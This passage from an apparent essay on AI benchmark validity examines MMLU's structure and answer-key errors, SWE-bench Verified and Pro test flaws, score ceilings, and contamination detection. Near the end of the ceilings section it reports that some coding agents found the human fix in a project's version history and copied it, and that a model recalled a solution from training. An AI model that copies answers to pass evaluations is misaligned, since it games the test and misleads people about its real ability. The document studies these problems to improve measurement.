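Their evidence starts with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They applied it to about 14 million answers from their 1,000 downloadable models. The two-parameter version of the method gives the chance that a model answers an item correctly as

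P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability. Ability has no natural unit, so the method assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The item's difficulty, *b*, is on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. For example, if an item has difficulty 0 and *a* is 2, models with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 have chances of 73% and 27%, so the item separates them well. If *a* is 0.2, their chances are about 52% and 48%, and the item gives almost no information about which model is better.

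Items that all models get right, or all get wrong, can't separate models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), which studied each MMLU subject separately, kept only the 13,382 of 14,042 items on which answers varied in both of its groups of models.

Paquin and Jain's difficulty estimates are very stable. When they split the 1,000 models into two random halves and estimated the difficulties from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. Their formula wrongly lets the chance of a correct answer fall to zero, although blind guessing on MMLU is right 25% of the time. They use a version with a 25% floor where this matters most.

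To test for separate abilities, the researchers divided the subjects as MMLU's designers had, into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and everything else. They assumed that each model had two abilities, one for each group of subjects, and estimated the correlation between them. If MMLU measured a single ability, the correlation would be 1. The estimate was 0.965, with practically no probability on values above 0.99. A simpler method, which compared scores on equally long sets of questions and corrected for measurement error, gave 0.977.

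Paquin and Jain have enough data to be confident that the two groups of subjects are not perfectly interchangeable. But the two abilities have a correlation of 0.965, which means they share about 93% of their variance. Paquin and Jain also hid 5% of the answers, about 700,000, and checked which version predicted them better. The version with two abilities did, by a statistically clear margin, but the average gain per answer was tiny, comparable to raising the probability given to the actual result from 70% to 70.02%. For 83.5% of the models, the two abilities lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. One exception is Qwen2-72B, a Chinese model tuned for reasoning, whose STEM ability is 0.88 standard deviations above its ability in other subjects.

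Paquin and Jain also computed nine features of each question's wording, such as the rarity of its words, the share of them that are names, and the number of reasoning steps it seems to require. They tested whether these features make questions harder in the same way in both groups of subjects. Together the features explain only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty, while a question's subject alone explains about 13.5%.

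Questions in the same subject share sources and style, so the real sample is closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 questions. With a strict allowance for this, the joint test of all nine features gives *p* = 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, whereas treating every question as independent evidence puts the difference between the two groups beyond doubt. Only the share of names still has a reliably different relationship with difficulty in the two groups. A higher share goes with harder questions in STEM and makes no difference elsewhere. The features predict difficulty somewhat better in STEM, but the effect size (Cohen's *q*) is 0.09, slightly below the 0.1 that conventionally counts as small.

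Even a larger difference would not show that MMLU mostly measures retrieval, because STEM is not the same as reasoning. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology requires a lot of recall and that formal logic falls outside STEM. The feature they designed to measure reasoning depth has almost the same relationship to difficulty in both groups (coefficients of 0.060 and 0.062). They cite a result from the developers of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, that better supports the retrieval view. Letting models write out their reasoning before answering didn't raise MMLU scores and sometimes lowered them.

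After allowing for guessing, they also found that more capable models lose slightly more accuracy than weaker ones as STEM questions call for deeper reasoning. The effect had first seemed much larger, with a correlation of −0.77. But simulated data with no such effect gave −0.90, because weak models already score close to what guessing would give and have little accuracy to lose. In the corrected analysis, if a model would otherwise have a 62.5% chance of answering a question correctly, one standard deviation more depth lowers that chance by about 5.6 points for an average model and about 7.2 points for a model one unit more capable.

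In the audit, 11 of the top 50 models by total score (22%) drop out of the top 50 when models are ranked on STEM alone. This isn't specific to STEM, since about as many drop out when models are ranked on random groups of subjects (22.4%). The score for the subject a buyer needs is still more useful to them than the total, such as STEM for engineering or law for legal work.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two abilities are the same. Height and vocabulary rise together across children aged 4 to 16, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary in a class of ten-year-olds. The models in the audit range from 3.2 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to more than 180 billion, and the largest tend to be better at everything. Among models of similar strength, the two abilities could be less closely correlated. Paquin and Jain also compared models of about equal overall ability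 from different families. Between Llama and Mixtral models, 42.9% of the items favoured one family to a moderate or large degree. Two models with the same total score may therefore get quite different questions right.

On these figures, "fundamentally separable" is too strong. The total is a reasonable summary of general exam performance for most open models, but it's a poor way to choose a model for a particular subject. It's unclear whether the same holds for closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

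### What SWE-bench Verified covers

The main doubt about SWE-bench Verified is its content validity. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which adds mathematical specifications to the benchmark's items, gives a count by project in its appendix.

| Project | Purpose | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building websites | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | Algebra | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | Documentation | 44 | 8.8% |
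| Matplotlib | Charts | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 22 | 4.4% |
| xarray | Labelled data tables | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | Running tests | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | Finding faults in code | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | Fetching web pages | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | Building websites | 1 | 0.2% |

A model that resolved every Django item could score 80% overall while failing more than a third of the other items. The overall score provides almost no information about how well a model handles Flask or seaborn.

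Most of the repairs are small. The median gold patch changes seven lines, the mean is 14.3, and 429 of the 500 patches touch a single file. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) compared patch size with the repair times that OpenAI's annotators had estimated. Repairs estimated to take under 15 minutes change five lines on average, those of 15 minutes to an hour (52% of the items) change 14, and those of one to four hours change 50. Only three items had estimates of over four hours.

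These times are guesses, and they may be too low. Brand and Denain mention a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which engineers solved six of the items. Four of the six were labeled "under 15 minutes" and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six items are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the code.

The repairs are small partly because of how the items were chosen. A merged pull request that also changes the tests is more likely to be an isolated fix than a redesign. The screening for Verified then reduced the share of long repairs. OpenAI estimated that about 22% of the original SWE-bench items would take more than an hour, compared with 9% in Verified, even though it kept every long repair that passed the screening. Long tasks are harder to describe completely, so a rule that removes unclear items will probably remove many of them.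 The Python items in SWE-bench Pro are much bigger, with a mean of 145.5 changed lines, although their issue texts are about as long.

Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were about 12 years old when Brand and Denain examined them in 2025. By their figures, 87% of the items are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

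Much of a software engineer's work is therefore missing or barely present. The benchmark includes no code in languages other than Python and none from private company systems, which a model is much less likely to have seen in training. Models don't have to design a system, build a large feature, interpret a vague request, review a colleague's code or keep a service running after a change, and they can't ask the person who reported the bug for details. Brand and Denain still regard a very high score as strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium issues in Python projects without help. They disagree with critics who call the benchmark unrealistic because some issues suggest a fix, since real bug reports often suggest one too.

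### A defensible claim for each benchmark

For a model that scores 90% on MMLU, a defensible claim would be:

> With five solved examples in the prompt, this model chose the listed answer to 90% of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. It can probably pick the right answer to most multiple-choice exam questions across MMLU's 57 subjects, but its accuracy in any one subject may differ a lot from 90%.

The firm that needs contract review should therefore ask for the score on professional law, though even that score measures only how well a model answers exam questions.

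For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified:

> In the stated harness, this model wrote patches that passed the tests for 400 of 500 issues. The 500 issues come from 12 popular open-source Python projects, and nearly half are from Django. The model can probably repair most small, clearly described bugs in projects like these.

Each claim is a modest prediction based on a count. The predictions depend on the answer key and the hidden tests being correct, and on the model not having already seen the solutions.

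## Checking the answer key and the hidden tests

Those predictions fail if the scoring is wrong. MMLU's answer key and SWE-bench's hidden tests can each lower a score by rejecting a right answer or raise it by accepting a wrong one.

### How scoring errors move a score

Suppose a model gives a right answer to a fraction *p* of the items. The scorer rejects a right answer with probability *r* and accepts a wrong one with probability *w*. Then

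expected score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 15% and *w* is 10%. A model that actually repairs 90% of the bugs would score 77.5%, and one that repairs 20% would score 25%. The two errors cancel out at 40%, so scores would be too low for models above that level and too high for models below it. They would range from 10% for a model that repaired nothing to 85% for a perfect one, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 7.5.

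The formula treats the errors as random, but in practice they recur on particular items. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the issue, it will reject nearly every correct patch on every run, so repeating the test doesn't average the error away. Such errors affect most models alike, unless one of them has seen the name in training.

If MMLU's answer key lists B for a question whose correct answer is C, a model that knows the answer loses the point and a model that guesses B gets it.

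### Errors in MMLU's key

The largest check of MMLU's key comes from Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?* Fourteen experts re-examined 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of the 57 subjects. They judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key listed that option. Where they could find the original source, they consulted it. The labelled questions form a dataset called MMLU-Redux, which sorts errors into five types:

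- **Unclear question.** One econometrics item refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in the question.
- **Unclear options.** Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source. Part of the question became option A, and the real option D disappeared.
- **No right option.** This can happen when someone cuts a list of five options to four and drops the right one.
- **Several right options.** Two options may be synonyms, for example.
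- **Wrong key.** One option is right, but the key lists another.

Some of the mistakes are obvious. For example, the answer key for one formal logic question marks (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* as correct and *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* as incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

More than 9% of the 5,700 sampled questions had an error. The sample gave every subject equal weight, whatever its size. After adjusting for this, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or about 910, have errors.

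Error rates vary widely by subject. In Virology, 57% of the sampled questions had an error, and in about a third of the sample the answer key was wrong. The rate was above 20% in Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry, and above 10% in Professional Law, the subject that matters to the firm looking for a contract reviewer. Many of the law questions also assume American law without stating it.

These rates are expert judgements, and the experts did not always agree. For five subjects, three annotators labelled the same questions. Their agreement on whether a question had an error was perfect (1.0) in Formal Logic but 0.67 in Virology. The finding that Virology's answer key is very unreliable is therefore more secure than the exact figure of 57%.

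Ten models scored only 55% to 60% on the original Virology test but 86% to 93% on its error-free questions. A reader of the original scores would have concluded that the models knew little virology, when the low scores were mostly due to errors in the answer key. Gema and colleagues emphasise changes in rank, for which the evidence is much weaker. The largest Llama 3.1 model was 16th on all questions and joint first on the error-free ones, but the first ranking included more than 50 models and the second only ten. Only 43 of the 100 sampled Virology questions were error-free, and the ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly, so three questions separate the top of that ranking from the bottom.

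Faulty items can also help detect memorisation. A model that works out its answers should do badly on them, because its correct answers won't match the key. In most of the seven worst subjects, models did worse on the faulty items, but in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some did at least as well on them as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the questions together with the key.

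This is only weak evidence, because "faulty" includes unclear questions, and a model can often guess what an unclear question means. If a law question doesn't say it concerns American law, a model that assumes it does will agree with the key without having seen it. A model may also share a common misconception with whoever wrote the key. The inference would be stronger if it used only items with a wrong key, and if models chose the key's answer far more often than the other wrong answers.

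### Tests that reject correct patches

The programmers who wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests wanted to check one particular change they could already see, so they had no reason to allow for other people's solutions.

This was the main problem OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove when they built Verified in 2024. They asked 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen items from the full set. Three developers separately gave each item two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how badly the issue text underspecified the task and one for how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove the item.

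Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for unclear issue texts and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults ruled out 68.3% of the items, leaving about 540 from which to choose the final 500.

In one rejected item, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. A natural repair would make the setting work, but the project's maintainers decided to phase it out. The hidden test requires a warning about this change, in the exact words the maintainers chose in a discussion that the model is not shown.

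OpenAI removed an item if even one developer objected to it, which surely excluded some good items, as OpenAI accepts. This rule might also have made the benchmark easier by removing hard items along with unfair ones. To check, OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated repair time. Scores rose within the bands too, most clearly for the shorter repairs. The removal of impossible items explains this better than a shift towards easy ones.

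However, the developers systematically rated the tests only on whether they would reject good patches. If they noticed that the tests would accept a bad patch, they could mention it in a free-text field.

It also missed many unfair tests. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI looked for suspicious items by running its model o3 64 times and picking out the 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every item they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

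In 49 of the 82 items, the tests require an implementation detail that a good solution doesn't need. One is from Pylint, a tool that finds faults in code. The issue is a request for a diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmer happened to create and which the issue doesn't mention. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file crashes on loading and the patch fails.

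In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench item describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven items had other problems.

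The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though The Decoder wrote that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. The 82 tasks known to be faulty are 16.4% of all 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one of the main causes of such failures. Unfair tests are probably far rarer among the other 362, though the audit did not measure this. The audit also could not have found many tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

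All 82 items had passed three reviews in 2024. It is difficult to tell from reading a test that it will reject a good solution, and much easier to find such tests by starting with the items that a strong model has repeatedly failed.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for patches that pass the tests but are wrong. From the patches that GPT-4 had produced for the full SWE-bench with a harness called SWE-agent, they kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers then compared each patch with the gold patch.

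They judged 78 of the 251 (31%) to have passed only because the tests were weak. Of these, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. One Django task was to make an ordered set reversible, and the tests accepted a patch whose output differed from the human fix's. The "different files" category is the least convincing, since a bug can sometimes be fixed well in more than one place.

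For another 82 patches (33%), the issue text or its comments gave away the solution. One SymPy report contained the exact code that fixed the problem. A copied fix is still correct, so the scoring is accurate, but the score becomes weaker evidence that the model can find a fix by itself.

Aleithan and colleagues treat both groups as suspicious and give two corrected scores, 3.97% and 5.49%, in place of the original 12.47%. The corrected scores seem to differ by 35 patches that were listed as resolved on the leaderboard but not confirmed by their logs. Excluding these leaves 91 good patches out of 2,294 items (3.97%), and including them gives 126 (5.49%). If weak tests are the only concern, it is fairer to compare the 251 confirmed passes (10.9%) with the 173 (7.5%) that remain after removing the 78. On Verified, the same agent passed 112 items, and the researchers judged 25 of those patches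 incorrect or incomplete.

Reading patches by hand is slow, so later studies had language models write extra tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran new tests on both the gold patch and the model's patch. If the two behaved differently, two of the researchers investigated why. One item, from the statistical charting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both the *x* and *y* values. An IBM agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only *x* had a gap.

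They found 26 items in Verified with inadequate tests. They also found a fault in the harness, which reads results from the test log. When a test's name and its result were on different lines, the harness could record the wrong name and lose track of the test. Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 items, but few changed whether a patch passed. Together, the two problems had let 169 wrong patches from 45 agents pass. Correcting them lowered the top score only from 55.0% to 53.6%, but this turned a narrow lead into a tie.

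Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found a larger effect in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They first took 877 passing patches for Verified from three agents and ran all of each project's tests, not just those in the files that the pull request edited. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed the full set of tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points. Any user of the benchmark could make this correction, because the tests already exist.

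Their second step used PatchDiff, a tool in which a language model writes tests that pass on one of two patches and fail on the other. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch. In one SymPy issue, creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off wrongly raises an error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which removes the error but also allows points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

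A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and classed 22 as certainly incorrect, four as correct and 51 as uncertain. Based on the certainly incorrect patches and those that only the full test suites caught, they estimated that 11% of passing patches are wrong and that this inflates scores by about six points. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the share would be about 30%.

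*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the most aggressive study, retested 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. A language model first wrote tests for code that the fix affected but the old tests missed. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that could still pass, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the agents' patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place.

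| Study | Passing patches for Verified | Judged wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 from one agent | 22% | 5 points |
| *UTBoost* | All those of 45 agents | 169 patches | 1.4 points for the leader |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | About 11% | About 6 points |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | 14.6 points on average |

The estimates differ because the agents differ, and because some researchers searched harder than others and they disagree about what makes a patch wrong. The main example in *SWE-ABS* illustrates the disagreement. A Django issue asks for the database password to be passed through an environment variable, which has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches don't, but they pass the original test because it uses a text password. The new test uses a number,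 so all 25 fail. But the issue, as the study summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an engineer in OpenAI's audit might have flagged the new test for checking something the issue didn't ask for.

Tightening tests to catch more wrong patches will probably also reject more right ones. The *SWE-ABS* researchers checked their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 items had copied peculiarities of the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Without the new tests for those 53 items, the average drop is 11.2 points instead of 14.6. I would treat Wang and colleagues' 11% as a cautious figure for wrong passes and 20% as a high one.

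### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Scale Labs, which made SWE-bench Pro, said that people had verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged developers not to switch to it. Its author had audited 100 random items with help from Claude and found that the most common fault was lenient tests. One item requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address. In another item, from a project called flipt, the tests require a bug that the human programmer introduced, which makes the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The tests were written before anyone noticed the bug.

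OpenAI reached a similar view in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public items and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code of each flagged item several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 items as broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each flagged item and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

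The faults were much the same as in Verified: overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that check too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an item from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions will fail.

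OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement. Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

An earlier estimate by Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark, supports this. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve had an AI judge assess attempts by ten model configurations at 30 random Pro items. The hidden tests wrongly rejected 24% and wrongly accepted 8.5%. These must be shares of all attempts, since they add up to the total error rate VentureBeat gives, about 32%. If these figures are right, Pro understated the models' true success rate by about 15 points. But the sample is small, and the judge can also make mistakes.

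SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks than Verified, but its tests are no better. When *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 150 Pro items, scores on those items fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

### Ceilings, and scores above them

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score an honest, fully capable test-taker could expect, given the flawed items. A flawed item lowers the ceiling only if it keeps a correct answer from earning credit. A lenient test doesn't lower it, because a correct patch still passes.

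For Verified, subtracting the 82 flawed items from 500 leaves 418, or 83.6%. For Pro, the lenient items must first be subtracted from the broken ones. The agent review found that lenient items made up 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 items, while the engineers found 9.4%, about 69. That leaves 170 or 180 broken items that may block a correct answer.

| Benchmark and review | Items | May block a right answer | Ceiling | High score |
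|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, February 2026 | 500 | 82 | 83.6% | 95% |
| Pro, agents and researcher | 731 | 170 | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| Pro, engineers | 731 | 180 | 75.4% | 80.3% |

MMLU's ceiling is less exact. A test-taker who answered every sound question correctly would score about 93.5% if they lost all the faulty ones, and about 95% if they got a quarter of those by chance. A two-point gap between models that both score above 90% may therefore be due more to errors in the answer key than to differences in knowledge.

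Models have scored higher on both coding benchmarks than they could by solving only the sound items. OpenAI gives 80.3% as the top result on Pro, which is 587 items. Even if that model solved every sound item, it must also have passed at least 26 of the supposedly blocked ones, or 36 by the engineers' count. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on Verified, which is 475 items, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 supposedly blocked items there.

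This is partly because "broken" items are not always impossible. In the February audit, OpenAI described the flawed items as extremely difficult or impossible, and it had selected items that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A model may choose the name `get_annotation` because it fits the style of the surrounding code. It may also notice and fix two unreported faults while fixing the reported one. Both passes are legitimate, and the second shows useful skill.

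The ceiling for Verified is higher if a fully able model can honestly pass some of the 82 items with unstated requirements. If it passed a quarter of them, the ceiling would be about 88%. To reach 95%, it would have to pass about 70% of them, which is hard to believe when the requirements include details like the exact name of a function the task doesn't mention.

A model that has seen the solution can pass tests that check for details the issue leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't spell out, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django. VentureBeat reports that some agents on SWE-bench Pro found the human fix in the project's version history and copied it.

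The reviewers may also have been wrong about some items. On Pro, the two reviews' totals differed by 49, and a few dozen misjudged items could account for a score only four to five points above the ceiling. Reviewer error is a much weaker explanation for the 95% on Verified, because most of the 82 verdicts would have to be wrong. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to look for leaked solutions, especially when the gap is large.

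Below the ceiling, wrong passes raise a model's score and unfair tests lower it. The model that scores 80% on Verified has 400 passes and 100 failures. If between 11% and 20% of its passes are wrong, 320 to 356 of them are correct. Up to 82 of its failures may also be correct patches that unfair tests rejected. Its true success rate on these 500 issues could therefore be anywhere from 64% to about 88%, without accounting for whether it had already seen the fixes.

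## Checking whether the model has seen the answers

A correct patch or a right answer on MMLU may come from memory if the item was in the model's training data.

Contamination raises two questions: whether the training data contained a benchmark item (exposure), and how many points the model gained from it (benefit). Exposure may bring no benefit, because the model may have forgotten the item or been able to answer it anyway. Most contamination tests detect exposure, but people often quote the results as if they measured benefit.

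### How test items get into training data

Developers train models on billions of web pages, many of them from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for 13,987 MMLU questions with their correct answers, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl. They found 4,077 of the questions there (29.1%), and 3,399 of those came with the answer. The overlap had grown quickly since 2020 because students and teachers share exam questions online. The overlap was only 1.1% for WinoGrande, a set of word puzzles that people wrote from scratch.

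SWE-bench fixes can enter training data more directly. Once maintainers merge a fix, it is part of the project's code, so a developer who downloads a recent copy of Django for training gets the fix too. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the benchmark's contents in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The collection contained all 12 projects from SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the gold patches. A model trained on it can therefore learn most of the answers without seeing the benchmark's own files.

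Altered versions of test items can remain in training data even after a developer has deleted every exact copy. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and an older model that has memorized a test item may reproduce a version of it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CodeAlpaca, a training set of coding exercises generated by GPT-3.5, contains reworded copies of 12.8% of the items in HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python exercises.

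### Searching for matching text

The usual way to find leaked items is to search the training data for long stretches of text that also appear in the benchmark. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. The search is quick, but it needs the training data, which developers seldom publish.

Text search also produces false positives. Two MMLU algebra questions concern different theorems but have the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), so a search can wrongly match one to the other.

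Missed copies are a bigger problem. In one GSM8K question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she "eats three for breakfast every morning". In a reworded version, she "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The problem and its answer are unchanged, but a search for ten matching words in a row finds no match.

To see how much such copies could matter, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the MMLU test questions until a text search could no longer match them to the originals. They then trained two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the reworded questions. The smaller version's MMLU score rose from 45.3% to 88.5%. After training on questions translated into Chinese, it scored 91.1% on the English test. The experiment shows that a filter can miss a leak that raises a score by more than 40 points. Accidental leaks may raise scores much less, because the training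 went through the reworded test 16 times, which is far more exposure than a model would get by accident.

Yang and colleagues proposed a better filter. For each test item, a program finds the training texts closest in meaning, and GPT-4 then checks whether any of them is the same question. This catches many paraphrases but still requires access to the training data.

Outsiders can search the web instead, as Li and colleagues did. In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar tried this on 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* They flagged a question if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, less than half of Li and colleagues' figure, probably because Reddy and Karmakar's program read only short extracts from each page. The rates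 for single subjects are very rough because each is based on nine questions. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, is six out of nine.

A web search can't settle whether a particular developer used a page. For that, a tester has to question the model.

### Asking for a missing option

Reddy and Karmakar also used a test devised by Deng and colleagues that needs only a model's written answers. The tester hides one wrong option, shows the model the rest of the question, tells it which option is correct and asks for the exact text of the hidden one. Knowing the subject should help little, because a question can have many possible wrong answers. A model that reproduces the hidden option exactly has probably seen the question before.

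But a model can sometimes guess a hidden option without having seen the question. If the visible options are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", anyone can supply the fourth. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran the test on newly written questions that no model could have seen, and three leading models still guessed a small share of the hidden options. They guessed considerably more on older benchmarks. The gap between old and new questions is therefore better evidence of a leak than the success rate on old questions alone.

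Reddy and Karmakar had no new questions for comparison. The six models they tested reproduced the hidden option exactly 14.2% of the time on average, and matched at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. In a second test, the models correctly filled in one missing word from the question 47.4% of the time. The researchers report "memorization signals" for 72.5% of the questions, counting success on either test and treating a half match as success on the first.

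That figure is far too high as an estimate of memorisation, because the researchers compare the missing-word results with the near-zero chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary. Language models learn by predicting words from their context. If a question about human body cells has 23 and 46 among its options, a model can fill in "chromosomes" without having seen the test.

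DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a technical fault. The model never reproduced an option or word exactly, had the highest rate of half matches (76.6%) and answered only 29% of a set of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to a special kind of memorisation, but a simpler explanation would be that a program misread the model's long answers.

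### Testing the order of the items

The methods described so far have no reliable false-alarm rate. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents one that does, under certain conditions. The questions in a benchmark are usually in an arbitrary order, so a model that was never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. If the file appeared several times in the training data, the model may have learned which question follows which.

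The tester cuts the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block *i*, the model gives the log-probability of the whole text, a measure of how expected the text is, first in the published order and then in many shuffled orders. The difference is

*s*ᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders).

A positive difference in one block could be luck, but if the average across all the blocks is further above zero than chance would explain, the model has probably seen the file. A standard statistical test, the *t*-test, gives the probability of an average at least that large if the model had not seen the file.

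Oren and colleagues checked the method by training a small model on Wikipedia text with known test sets mixed in. The method detected every test set that appeared ten or more times, with results that would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tries. It missed all three test sets that appeared once, and became reliable at about four copies. Missing single copies may not matter much, since earlier research cited in the paper found that one copy hardly affects a model's score.

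The guarantee fails if the order isn't arbitrary, for example if similar questions are grouped together. On at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, the test flagged GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on medical research papers, though neither could have seen the files. For the other 43 files combined, the result was mildly suspicious for Llama 2 (*p* = 0.014) and Mistral 7B (*p* = 0.011). Oren and colleagues treat these figures as a hint, not proof.

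The method can't detect whether a model was trained on paraphrased questions, or on questions that appeared one at a time on exam websites. It also needs log-probabilities for long texts, but the companies behind leading closed models generally provide only written answers.

### Letting the model keep writing

The most direct evidence comes from models that recite test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models on 20 benchmarks in November 2026. A base model has finished its general training on text but not the further training that makes it a chat assistant. After answering a question, it tends to write another question in the same format.

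The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and turned off the settings that normally stop it after the answer. They then compared everything it wrote next with the rest of the test. They counted an item as leaked only if the model had written the complete question, all its options and the right answer, exactly as in the test except for capitals and spacing. None of that text was in the prompt, so the model could hardly have worked it out.

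After answering the first MMLU question on abstract algebra, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three questions in the order of the test file. On HumanEval, it reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble".

| Base model | Developer | MMLU questions reproduced | With options and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 1.5% | 0.5% |
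| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

ERNIE's 6.9% is about 970 questions. Other benchmarks had leaked much more. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a set of school science questions) and 34.6% of GPQA.

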